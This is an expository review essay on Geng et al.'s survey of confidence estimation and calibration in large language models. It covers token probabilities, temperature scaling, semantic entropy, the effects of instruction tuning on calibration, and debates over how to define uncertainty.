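# Geng et al.'s survey of confidence estimation and calibration in large language models

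## What the survey covers and how language models produce probabilities

*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2024) is a review article by Jiahui Geng, Fengyu Cai, Yuxia Wang, Heinz Koeppl, Preslav Nakov and Iryna Gurevych. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false statements as fluently as true ones. The survey gathers research on two partial remedies. Confidence estimation gives an answer a score meant to show how likely it is to be correct. Calibration makes these scores match actual accuracy, so that answers scored at 70% are correct 70% of the time.

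The survey describes several practical uses for confidence scores. A program can use them to flag likely hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact) or to decline a question that has no clear answer. One system drafts the upcoming text and retrieves relevant documents if the draft contains low-confidence words.

The survey exists in two versions by the same six authors, and they are organized differently. *A Survey of Language Model Confidence Estimation and Calibration* (2023), posted in November of that year, sorts the research by type of model. It covers discriminative models, which choose a label from a fixed list, and generative models, which write text. Tasks for generative models appear only as subsections. The second version dates from March 2024 and was published that June at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. It sorts the research by task, into generation,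 where the model writes freely, and classification, where it picks from given options. Most of the old chapter on discriminative models moved to an appendix.

The new organization fits how people use these systems. The first version already acknowledged that generative models do a lot of classification, so its "generative" category covered most of what a reader in 2024 would care about. The task also determines what kind of probability is available.

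### From scores to the probability of an answer

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step, the network takes in the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

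*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

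The probability of a complete answer follows by multiplication. For three tokens, with the bar read as "given":

P(answer | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂)

In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook example, the continuation "all the fish" begins with "all", which has probability .44. The probability of "the" after "all" is .77. They don't give a probability for "fish", but if it is .50, the probability of the whole continuation is .44 × .77 × .50, or about .17.

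That .17 is the chance that the model, drawing tokens at random from these probabilities, writes exactly those three tokens. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether it also tracks the chance that the answer is right. Another problem is that the product shrinks as answers get longer. Ten tokens at .90 each come to .35, even though no single token was in much doubt.

Researchers therefore correct for length, often by taking the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of .17, or .55. The first version of the survey also lists the lowest token probability (.44 in the example), the average token probability (.57), and the average entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary at each step. It also describes a refinement that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the sentence's meaning. The probability scores for this three-token answer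 therefore range from .17 to .57, depending on which measure the researcher chooses.

The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature, a number by which the program divides every logit before applying softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, and 0.1 raises it to .95, with the same network and prompt. Calibration researchers use this setting in a method called temperature scaling, in which they look for the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers. Geng and colleagues attribute the method's popularity to its low complexity and efficiency.

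A classifier is simpler because it applies softmax once, over a list of labels. Developers often build one from an encoder, a network such as BERT that reads text but doesn't generate it, and train it on labelled examples. If a review gets .80 for "positive" and .20 for "negative", those two probabilities cover every answer the classifier can give. Free text has no such list of answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token strings, and several of them may mean the same thing.

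A generative model can also classify text. Jurafsky and Martin give it the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Multiple-choice tests work the same way with the letters A to D. However, implementations of MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question, score answers differently. The original compares the probabilities of the four letters, HELM considers the whole vocabulary, and Harness uses the length-corrected probability of the full answer. Geng and colleagues warn that the choice of scoring method can change which model ranks higher.

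In the survey's chapter on classification, "calibration" mostly means removing a model's bias towards particular labels or positions. One method gives the model a blank input such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. If the blank input gets .70 for "positive" and .30 for "negative", the method divides later probabilities by those figures, so a review that also scores .70 and .30 counts as a tie. This can raise accuracy, but it does not by itself ensure that predictions with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time.

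### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers train a language model in stages, and its probabilities depend heavily on the stage. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and after that on people's preferences between alternative replies, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the preferred kind of reply. The result is usually called an instruction-tuned model, and public chatbots are models of this type.

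There is good reason to expect base models to be fairly well calibrated. Pretraining penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a set of predictions carries 70% confidence but comes true 60% of the time. With only two possible outcomes, the average penalty is about .696, and lowering the confidence to 60% reduces it to .673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining should not miss such easy improvements. They prove part of the argument and support the rest with experiments. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the same penalty, and reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning.

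Later training makes calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They also ran each tuned model with and without the chat format, the markup that separates the user's words from the assistant's, to measure its effect separately from that of tuning. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The chat format widened the gap by another 2.7 points.

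Individual models varied widely around the averages. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the gap grew from about 6 points to 11, while for the smallest Gemma it grew from 6 to 42, even though that model's accuracy rose from 49% to 58%. Even when asked to state their confidence, the tuned versions remained worse calibrated than the base versions. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in free-text answers, and also found that base models lose their calibration when they reason step by step before answering.

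I would not lean on any claim that "language models are well calibrated", then, without knowing which kind of model it concerns.

 A result for a base model says little about the chatbot built from it.

### Six sources of confidence scores

Geng and colleagues group confidence estimation methods for free text by the access they require. White-box methods need the model's internals, while black-box methods need only its output text. Each group includes three sources of confidence estimates.

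The first source for white-box methods is the token probabilities already described. The second is the network's internal states, which are the numbers it computes before it produces an output. In one early method, researchers sampled many answers to each question, marked them right or wrong, and used the results to train a small add-on that predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. The third source is the meaning of the answers. The researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how the probability is spread over the groups.

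A researcher who can see only a model's text, known as the black-box setting, can estimate its confidence in three ways. The first is to ask the model for its confidence, as a number or a word such as "high", or to infer it from hedges like "most probably". The second is consistency, which means asking the same question repeatedly and checking how far the answers agree. The third, added in the survey's second version, is to use a surrogate, a second model with open internals, and substitute its token probabilities for the ones the researcher cannot see. Some methods combine sources, and the survey cites one that uses all three black-box sources.

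Each black-box source of confidence relies on an assumption that can fail. A model's stated confidence often differs from its token probabilities, as the first version noted. Checking for consistency across answers cannot reveal a mistake that the model repeats every time. A surrogate model helps only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models.

These weaknesses matter more now because companies withhold much of the information that white-box methods need. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google gives developers probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, OpenAI gives none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never given any. Google may now provide even less. In a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer reports getting no token probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older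 Gemini 2.5 Flash still supplied them. Researchers can still fully inspect models with downloadable weights.

Later papers vary in how they classify these methods. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) keeps the division into white-box and black-box methods and counts token probabilities as white-box. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* counts a token-probability method as black-box. This is reasonable when a company supplies the probabilities without the network, but it means readers can't tell from the label alone what access a method needs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts text-only methods into five families, with no separate family for surrogates: stated confidence, sampling, explanations, several models working together, and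 hybrids.

### Limits the authors admit

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments and may have missed important work because the field moves quickly. The lack of experiments matters more to anyone choosing a method, because the studies they cite used different models and questions, so a reader cannot rank methods by comparing figures across them. Xia, Xu and colleagues later tested multiple methods across several datasets in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*.

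A third limit is the survey's age. The models in its tables, such as GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, are now outdated. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* covers 80 newer ones, with up to 671 billion parameters. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, place the survey among those that deal with one question and one answer, whereas many current systems are agents, which plan, call other software and work through dozens of steps. The 120 papers at the core of their review include almost no work on agents from before 2024.

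## How the survey defines confidence and calibration, and who disagrees

Geng and colleagues define confidence with two equations. In both, x is a question, y is the correct answer, ŷ is the answer the model gave, and conf(x, ŷ) is the score for that answer. Equation 1 describes relative confidence. For any two questions i and j:

conf(xᵢ, ŷᵢ) ≤ conf(xⱼ, ŷⱼ) ⟺ P(ŷᵢ = yᵢ | xᵢ) ≤ P(ŷⱼ = yⱼ | xⱼ)

The double arrow means "exactly when", so one answer scores no higher than another exactly when it is no more likely to be correct. Only the order of the scores matters, so three answers could have scores of 3, 40 and 900.

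Equation 2 describes absolute confidence, where the numbers themselves have to be right:

P(ŷ = y | conf(x, ŷ) = q) = q

An estimation method gives each answer a confidence score, and the scores are calibrated if, among all the answers with a score of q, a fraction q are correct. Geng and colleagues write that the definition of absolute confidence originally inspired calibration techniques, but they never contrast estimation and calibration at length, so readers have to work out the difference from the equations.

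Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get five right. Model A gives its right answers a score of .99 and its wrong ones .90. These scores rank the answers perfectly, so a user who discards everything below .95 keeps only the five right answers. But the values are badly off, because nine in ten of the answers at .90 should be right and none is. Model B gives every answer .50. Half of them are right, so equation 2 holds exactly, but the user can't tell from the scores which answers to trust more.

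Equation 2 permits this because it averages over all answers with the same score. Lin, Lan and colleagues make the same point about constant scores, and note that by 1983 statisticians had separated calibration from the ability to tell cases apart. Equation 1 compares answers' chances of being correct, while a test shows only which answers were right. If Model B had a 50% chance of getting each of the ten questions right, its identical scores would satisfy equation 1 as well. The example assumes that the right answers were more likely to be correct from the start.

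Model A is also easier to fix. A rule that turns .99 into 1 and .90 into 0 would correct these ten scores, but no rule based only on Model B's scores can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) first designed scores for ranking, some of them on scales with no obvious meaning, and then calibrated them with histogram binning, which sorts the scores into groups (here 15) and replaces each score with its group's accuracy on questions with known answers. Afterwards, one of their scores for the language model LLaMA differed from actual accuracy on trivia questions by only 2.6 percentage points on average.

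### Calibration methods with other aims

Many of the methods that the survey lists under "calibration" do not try to satisfy equation 2.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, so the most likely label stays the most likely and accuracy doesn't change. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) gives the rule for choosing T, which is to minimise the total of −log(probability of the correct label) over the questions with known answers. This penalty is largest for confident mistakes, so an overconfident model ends up with a T above 1, which spreads its probabilities more evenly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the survey's source for the method, found that newer networks were less well calibrated than older ones even though they made fewer errors, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective fix.

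Adjusting a single temperature has limits, though. If each of Model A's questions had two options, the best temperature would be about 5, and the scores would fall to .71 for the right answers and .61 for the wrong ones. The wrong answers' scores would still be far too high, and the right answers' scores would now be too low. The average gap between confidence and accuracy would fall only from .46 to .45. With two options, no temperature can lower the preferred answer's score below .50. Geng and colleagues also cite evidence that temperature scaling works well on material similar to the questions used for fitting, while label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty, does better on unfamiliar material.

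Sequence likelihood calibration aims instead to improve the generated text. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022) adds a third training stage after pretraining and fine-tuning. The model generates several candidate texts for each input, and a program scores each one by its similarity to a reference text. Further training brings the candidates' probabilities into line with these scores, while a second term in the training objective keeps the model close to where it started. According to Geng and colleagues, ordinary training gives the model only one good text per input, so it doesn't learn how to rank the alternatives.

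The result is closer to equation 1 than to equation 2, but it ranks only candidates for the same input and uses similarity instead of correctness. The best summary of an article might have a probability of one in a billion both before and after the procedure, so this probability can't be read as the chance that the summary is right.

Contextual calibration, the blank-input method from the survey's chapter on classification, tries to remove label bias. If the blank input again gets .70 for "positive" and .30 for "negative", a film review with .60 and .40 changes as follows:

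.60 / .70 = .86 for "positive", and .40 / .30 = 1.33 for "negative"

These become .39 and .61 when rescaled to add up to 1, and the answer changes to "negative". This may well be an improvement, since "positive" was less likely with the review than without one. But the procedure used no questions with known answers, so it doesn't check whether answers given with a confidence of .61 are correct 61% of the time, as equation 2 requires.

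*Calibrate Before Use* (2021), which introduced the method, mainly reports gains in accuracy. On a test of sorting news stories by topic, the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% with no examples in the prompt, and from 79.1% to 84.3% with eight.

The blank input isn't always neutral, either. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two texts match, and the model leans towards "yes". Dividing by those probabilities adds a bias instead of removing one. A later variant that uses random words instead of "N/A" failed on the same task.

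### Whether uncertainty belongs to the question or the answer

The main disagreement over definitions is about the word "uncertainty". Geng and colleagues define confidence and uncertainty together, as the degree of certainty that accompanies a prediction, and note that the two terms "are often used interchangeably". In that usage, high confidence is low uncertainty. Lin, Trivedi and Sun instead define uncertainty, U(x), as a property of the question that measures how widely the model's possible answers spread, and confidence, C(x, s), as a property of one particular answer s. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definitions as Lin, Trivedi and Sun, but this is not independent support, since Zhen Lin is an author of both papers.

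Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives Paris a probability of .9 and Rome .1. Its uncertainty is low, with an entropy of .47 bits compared with 1 bit for an even split. If the model draws its answer at random according to these probabilities, it will output Rome one time in ten. The uncertainty is still .47 bits, because the question hasn't changed, but the confidence in this answer is only .1. A user who takes low uncertainty to mean high confidence will trust Rome. Liu and colleagues point out that such cases are common in text generation because models usually draw their answers at random.

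The survey's equations fit the stricter definition, since conf(x, ŷ) depends on the answer as well as the question. Its list of methods is more ambiguous because it groups together several measures by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, some of which can score each answer separately while another gives only one value per question. Liu and colleagues mark this difference in their overview of methods, but not consistently. They list semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, as providing confidence, while Lin, Trivedi and Sun class it as uncertainty.

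Lin, Trivedi and Sun also tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They used four models and three question sets, with 20 sampled answers to each question. They used GPT-3.5 to grade each answer against a reference answer, and its grades matched human judgement about 95% of the time in a sample.

One of their measures allows an especially clean comparison because it computes confidence and uncertainty from the same information. A small classifier estimates how much each pair of answers agrees in meaning. The confidence in an answer is its average agreement with the whole set of 20, and the uncertainty of the question is 1 minus the average of those 20 confidence scores. The only difference is that uncertainty gives all 20 answers the same score. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, as a percentage. Each cell lists the figure for uncertainty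 first, then the one for confidence.

| Model | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 87.1 → 94.6 | 78.2 → 84.9 | 75.9 → 84.0 |
| OPT | 87.2 → 92.8 | 76.5 → 84.1 | 77.9 → 83.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.1 → 89.4 | 77.8 → 76.8 | 76.3 → 76.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.7 → 80.5 | 71.5 → 69.4 | 67.4 → 67.8 |

Using confidence raises the score by roughly 6 to 8 points for LLaMA and OPT. For LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 it makes almost no difference, and on CoQA it does slightly worse. Lin, Trivedi and Sun conclude that confidence more reliably indicates whether a given answer is correct, but on this measure their results support that for only two of the four models.

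Their paper also contains a likely explanation. They calculated the best result any score could achieve on a related measure, the accuracy of the remaining answers as a program discards more and more of the least trusted ones. For LLaMA on Natural Questions, the ceiling is 47.7% with one score per question and 57.7% with one score per answer. For GPT-3.5, the ceilings are 90.7% and 92.0%. For most questions, GPT-3.5's 20 answers were apparently either all correct or all incorrect, so scoring each answer separately could improve the result only slightly.

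There is a fair argument for the survey's simpler usage when a model nearly always gives the same answer, because a score for the question is then nearly a score for the answer. The same is true of a classifier that always picks its most likely label. Liu and colleagues note that confidence and uncertainty are exact opposites under the assumption that uncertainty is the negative of the highest available confidence, or U(x) = −maxₛ C(x, s). In free text the match is only approximate, because a program that picks the most likely token at every step may still miss the most likely complete answer. Liu and colleagues sometimes follow the looser wording of the papers they review.

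The looser usage causes trouble when a program draws several answers to a question and has to choose one, because a measure of uncertainty gives them all the same value. Lin, Trivedi and Sun found that choosing the answer with the highest confidence significantly raised accuracy with most of their confidence measures, without the program refusing any questions.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

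Geng and colleagues also divide uncertainty by its cause, following a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, for instance when a question has more than one reasonable answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, which may lack the knowledge it needs. Lin, Trivedi and Sun illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, and more training can't determine which year the user wants. By contrast, a model that writes poor mathematical proofs might improve with more training on mathematics.

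The usual way to separate the two kinds is to compare several plausible versions of a model, such as networks that researchers trained independently:

total entropy = average entropy within each version + disagreement between versions

The average uncertainty within versions counts as aleatoric, and the disagreement between them as epistemic. If two versions both give "yes" a probability of .5 on a yes-or-no question, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the average probability is still .5 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. A single confidence score of .5 could not distinguish the two cases.

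This is hard to apply to a language model. Lin, Lan and colleagues explain that a deployed model is a single network, so there are no other versions to compare its predictions with. The formula then classes all uncertainty as aleatoric, including uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. Researchers try to get around this with substitutes for separate models, such as several small add-ons to the same network.

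Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the split is unhelpful for chatbots and other language model agents, partly because its definitions contradict each other. Suppose again that only two versions remain plausible, one certain of "yes" and one certain of "no". Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement will call it maximal. Others define it by how many versions still fit the data, and will call it close to zero because only two remain out of an infinite range. A third group defines it by how near the question lies to the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

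Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Researchers who take the straight line as given call this error irreducible, and therefore aleatoric. Others would call it reducible, because a curve would fit better.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations of .8 to .999, so the two estimates put cases in nearly the same order. The chart they reproduce from those experiments is for image classifiers, so it is indirect evidence about language models.

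Kirchhof and colleagues argue that in a conversation, whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the chatbot does next. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. Given only that message, better knowledge would not remove the uncertainty, so it looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, so the uncertainty is reducible and looks epistemic. Once the chatbot stops asking, whatever uncertainty remains is aleatoric again. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous. They would rather see research on detecting missing details, asking useful follow-up questions, and explaining in words which possibilities remain.

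They do accept that the old terms have uses, such as in choosing new training examples, provided that authors define them. Liu and colleagues take a middle position. They keep the two terms but consider them insufficient for language models, and sort uncertainty by whether it arises in the input, the reasoning, the model's parameters or the prediction. Each of these can involve either kind of uncertainty or both.

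Lin, Lan and colleagues defend the split on practical grounds. An agent should respond to an ambiguous request by asking a clarifying question, and to a missing fact by searching or handing the task to someone else, but it can't tell from one combined score which to do. They also cite evidence that small add-ons that read a model's internal states can distinguish inherently unanswerable questions from those a larger model could answer. They concede that the distinction is less clear when an agent uses tools, since it can often reduce the noise in a search result by searching again.

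The two sides are closer than they appear, because a chatbot that asks good follow-up questions, as Kirchhof and colleagues want, has to notice that the user left something out, which is largely what the aleatoric label was for. Equation 2 can't help with this because it treats a .5 from ambiguity the same as a .5 from ignorance. One method the survey cites handles ambiguity separately. It writes several clarified versions of a question and checks whether the model's answers differ between them. If they do, the method attributes the disagreement to the question's wording.

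## Whether free-text answers can be calibrated like class labels

A classifier chooses from a short list of possible answers, but free text has no such list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token strings, too many for any program to score. Geng et al. list this first among the reasons classifier methods do not carry over directly to language models.

The number of possible answers might be manageable, since a few strings often hold most of the probability. The harder problem is that many strings mean the same thing. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of .4, "It's Paris" .3, "The capital is Paris" .1 and "Rome" .2. The most likely string has a probability of only .4, but the three strings that mean Paris total .8. If the model is right on 80% of such questions, it will look badly underconfident when the top string's probability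 is used as its confidence, even though it is well calibrated once the probabilities of strings with the same meaning are added together.

The same words can also mean different things in different contexts, as the survey's first version points out. "Paris" is a city in answer to one question and a Trojan prince in answer to another, so a program can't compare two answers without the question.

According to Geng and colleagues, the examples in a prompt, and even their order, can make results unstable, so calibration measured with one prompt may not hold with another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

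### What length normalisation does

Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes the penalty for length. If every token has a probability of .9, a five-token answer has a probability of .59 and a twenty-token answer .12, but both get a normalised score of .9.

The normalised score is not the probability of any event, though. A twenty-token sentence also scores about .9 if nineteen tokens are certain and one, a person's name, has a probability of .12. If the name is wrong, the sentence is false, but the score doesn't show that the name was the one uncertain token.

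Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, explain that normalising by length assumes longer answers are, on average, no more uncertain than shorter ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but it is doubtful for trivia questions, where the reference answer is a word or two and a long reply may itself be a sign of uncertainty. In their experiments, normalising had a large effect on CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage whose answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are short.

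### Multiple-choice tests have similar problems

Giving a language model a fixed list of options does not fully turn it into a classifier, because it still spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. Suppose the correct option is A, and the model's next-token probabilities are .40 for "The", .30 for "A", .20 for "B" and .05 each for "C" and "D". The three ways of scoring MMLU can disagree about this answer. The original implementation marks it right because "A" is the most probable of the four letters, while HELM marks it wrong because "The" is the most probable token overall. Harness scores the full text of each option, so it could pick any of the four. The confidence in A also depends on which tokens are counted, since it is .30 over the whole vocabulary but .50 over the four letters.

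These differences are large. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running all three protocols on the same models. Analytics India Magazine reports that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored .488 with Harness, against a published .637 with the original code, and that the order of the models changed. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that HELM's developers later had the model write out the letter. The letter is enough to measure accuracy, but it comes with no confidence score.

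Scoring the options' full texts again makes the result depend on wording. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a list that contains "computer" but not "PC". Any probability the model puts on "PC" is not counted towards "computer", so a wrong option may score higher. They adjust each option's score for how likely the option is in that kind of task before the model sees the question, much as contextual calibration does with labels. This can improve the choice of option, but the adjusted score is no longer a probability of being right.

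*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives an upper limit on the harm this competition can do. Suppose the two leading options have probabilities of .60 and .25, and all other strings together have .15. Even if the whole .15 belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only .40, so the first would still be chosen. Calibration remains a problem because the confidence in the first option could be anywhere from .60 to .75, depending on how much of the .15 belongs to its synonyms.

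### Semantic entropy

Geng and colleagues say that methods combining token probabilities with meaning get outstanding results on open-domain questions. Their leading example is Kuhn and colleagues' semantic entropy, which takes three steps.

First, the program samples several answers to the same question. Second, it groups the answers that mean the same thing. A smaller network, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares two answers at a time, each attached to the question. If each implies the other, they go in the same group. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these judgements by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Third, the program adds up the probabilities of the strings in each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

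semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × log P(meaning)

In one of their examples, a model gives "Paris" a probability of .5, "Rome" .4 and "London" .1, so the entropy is 1.36 bits. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the ordinary entropy doesn't change, because there are still three strings with the same probabilities. The semantic entropy falls to .47 bits, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning with probability .9, and "London" keeps its .1.

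The main experiment used ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the ten answers contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of .83, better than ordinary entropy with or without length normalisation. Much of the benefit came from grouping answers by meaning, since counting the different meanings alone reached .79. The entropy calculation added more on CoQA, where semantic entropy reached .77 and the count reached .66.

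Semantic entropy can rank questions, but it does not give the chance that an answer is right. Kuhn and colleagues defended that choice by arguing that testing calibration would require the total probability of every possible way to say the correct answer, which they called intractable for free text. In their table of methods, Geng and colleagues instead list the paper's confidence measure as the summed probability of each group of answers with the same meaning. This differs from the entropy and is close to the quantity that later researchers managed to test.

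### Treating meanings as labels

Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the intractable sum by sampling 50 responses to a question. They group responses with the same meaning, using text-matching rules or a second language model, so they don't have to list every possible wording. If 40 responses mean Paris, the prediction is Paris and the estimated confidence is .8, with a standard error of about .06. This treats the language model as a classifier over meanings, so its calibration can be tested in the usual way. Among questions with a confidence of .8, the most common answer should be correct 80% of the time.

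Pretraining never asks for this directly. The explanation they propose has three steps.

The first is a theorem that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would reduce its training loss. A typical adjustment applies whenever the top meaning has a probability of 70%, and lowers the probability of every string with that meaning until they total 60%. They prove the theorem fully, along with a version for models that are only nearly calibrated.

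The second step is to assume that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement. An earlier theorem about somewhat larger and smaller networks partly supports this assumption.

The third step concerns when such an adjustment is easy. The model writes one token at a time, so it has to carry out a change to whole answers by changing individual tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the new probability of each token is proportional to

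old probability × [1 + (k − 1) × g]

Here g is the chance that the answer will have the top meaning if this token comes next, and k sets the strength of the adjustment. Lowering Paris from 70% to 60% requires a k of about .64. If the answer opens with "Paris", g is 1, and the token's probability falls by 14% after rescaling. If it opens with "Rome", g is 0, and the token's probability rises by a third. If it opens with "The" and still has a 70% chance of ending in Paris, the probability of "The" stays the same, and the correction comes later in the sentence.

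The adjustment is therefore simple if the network can already compute g, including at the start. This proves that a small addition to the network could represent the change, but not that training would find it. The resulting prediction is that a base model will be calibrated when it can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

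They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets were mathematical (GSM8K, with school problems, and OpenMathInstruct, with mostly competition problems) and two were factual (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The calibration error is a smoothed form of the usual average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct, the errors were:

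| Version | Short answer | Full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | .030 | .024 | .202 |
| Instruction-tuned | .951 | .504 | .154 |

Nearly all base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they gave short or one-sentence answers. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size.

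Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct, but it often led the others only narrowly. If 30 of 50 attempts at each problem agree and the majority is always right, the confidence is 0.6 and the accuracy is 1. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its final answer before it starts. To check, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone, for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and all three styles. The combinations whose answer distributions were easy to predict were also the well-calibrated ones.

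The .951 error in the table should not be taken as the usual effect of tuning. An error that large requires near-total confidence and an accuracy of about 5% at most. Answer extraction may account for some of it, since Qwen models often started reasoning when asked for a single word, and the researchers had to filter out such replies by length. On the same questions, all six errors for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model were .262 or lower.

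### How far instruction tuning is to blame

The theory predicts calibration after any training that uses the same penalty as pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example replies. It makes no such prediction for reinforcement learning or for DPO, a method that trains on preferences between pairs of replies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning only, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

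Other results fit this division less well. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised tuning can also harm calibration, and that label smoothing reduced calibration error for every model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy. The harm from tuning may be compatible with the theory, which predicts calibration only on material like the training data. This study tuned models on general instructions and then tested them on multiple-choice exams.

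Tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models at recognising what a user is asking for. Calibration got worse after tuning in five pairs and better in three. The error of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from .173 to .066. The paper describes its confidence measure as approximate, and the task is narrow, so these results do not overturn the average increase of 13 points that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU.

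The damage may also be avoidable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a form of reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for correct answers and one for agreement among the model's sampled answers that tracks their correctness.

### Where treating meanings as labels fails

Nakkiran and colleagues' result applies to the most common of 50 answers. A chatbot user normally sees only one answer, which may not be the most common, and generating 50 samples per question takes a lot of computation. The most common answer's share of the samples also slightly overestimates the model's probability of giving that answer. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group averages 62% of ten samples and 56% of 50. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) removes this bias by using one set of samples to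 choose the answer and a separate set to estimate its confidence.

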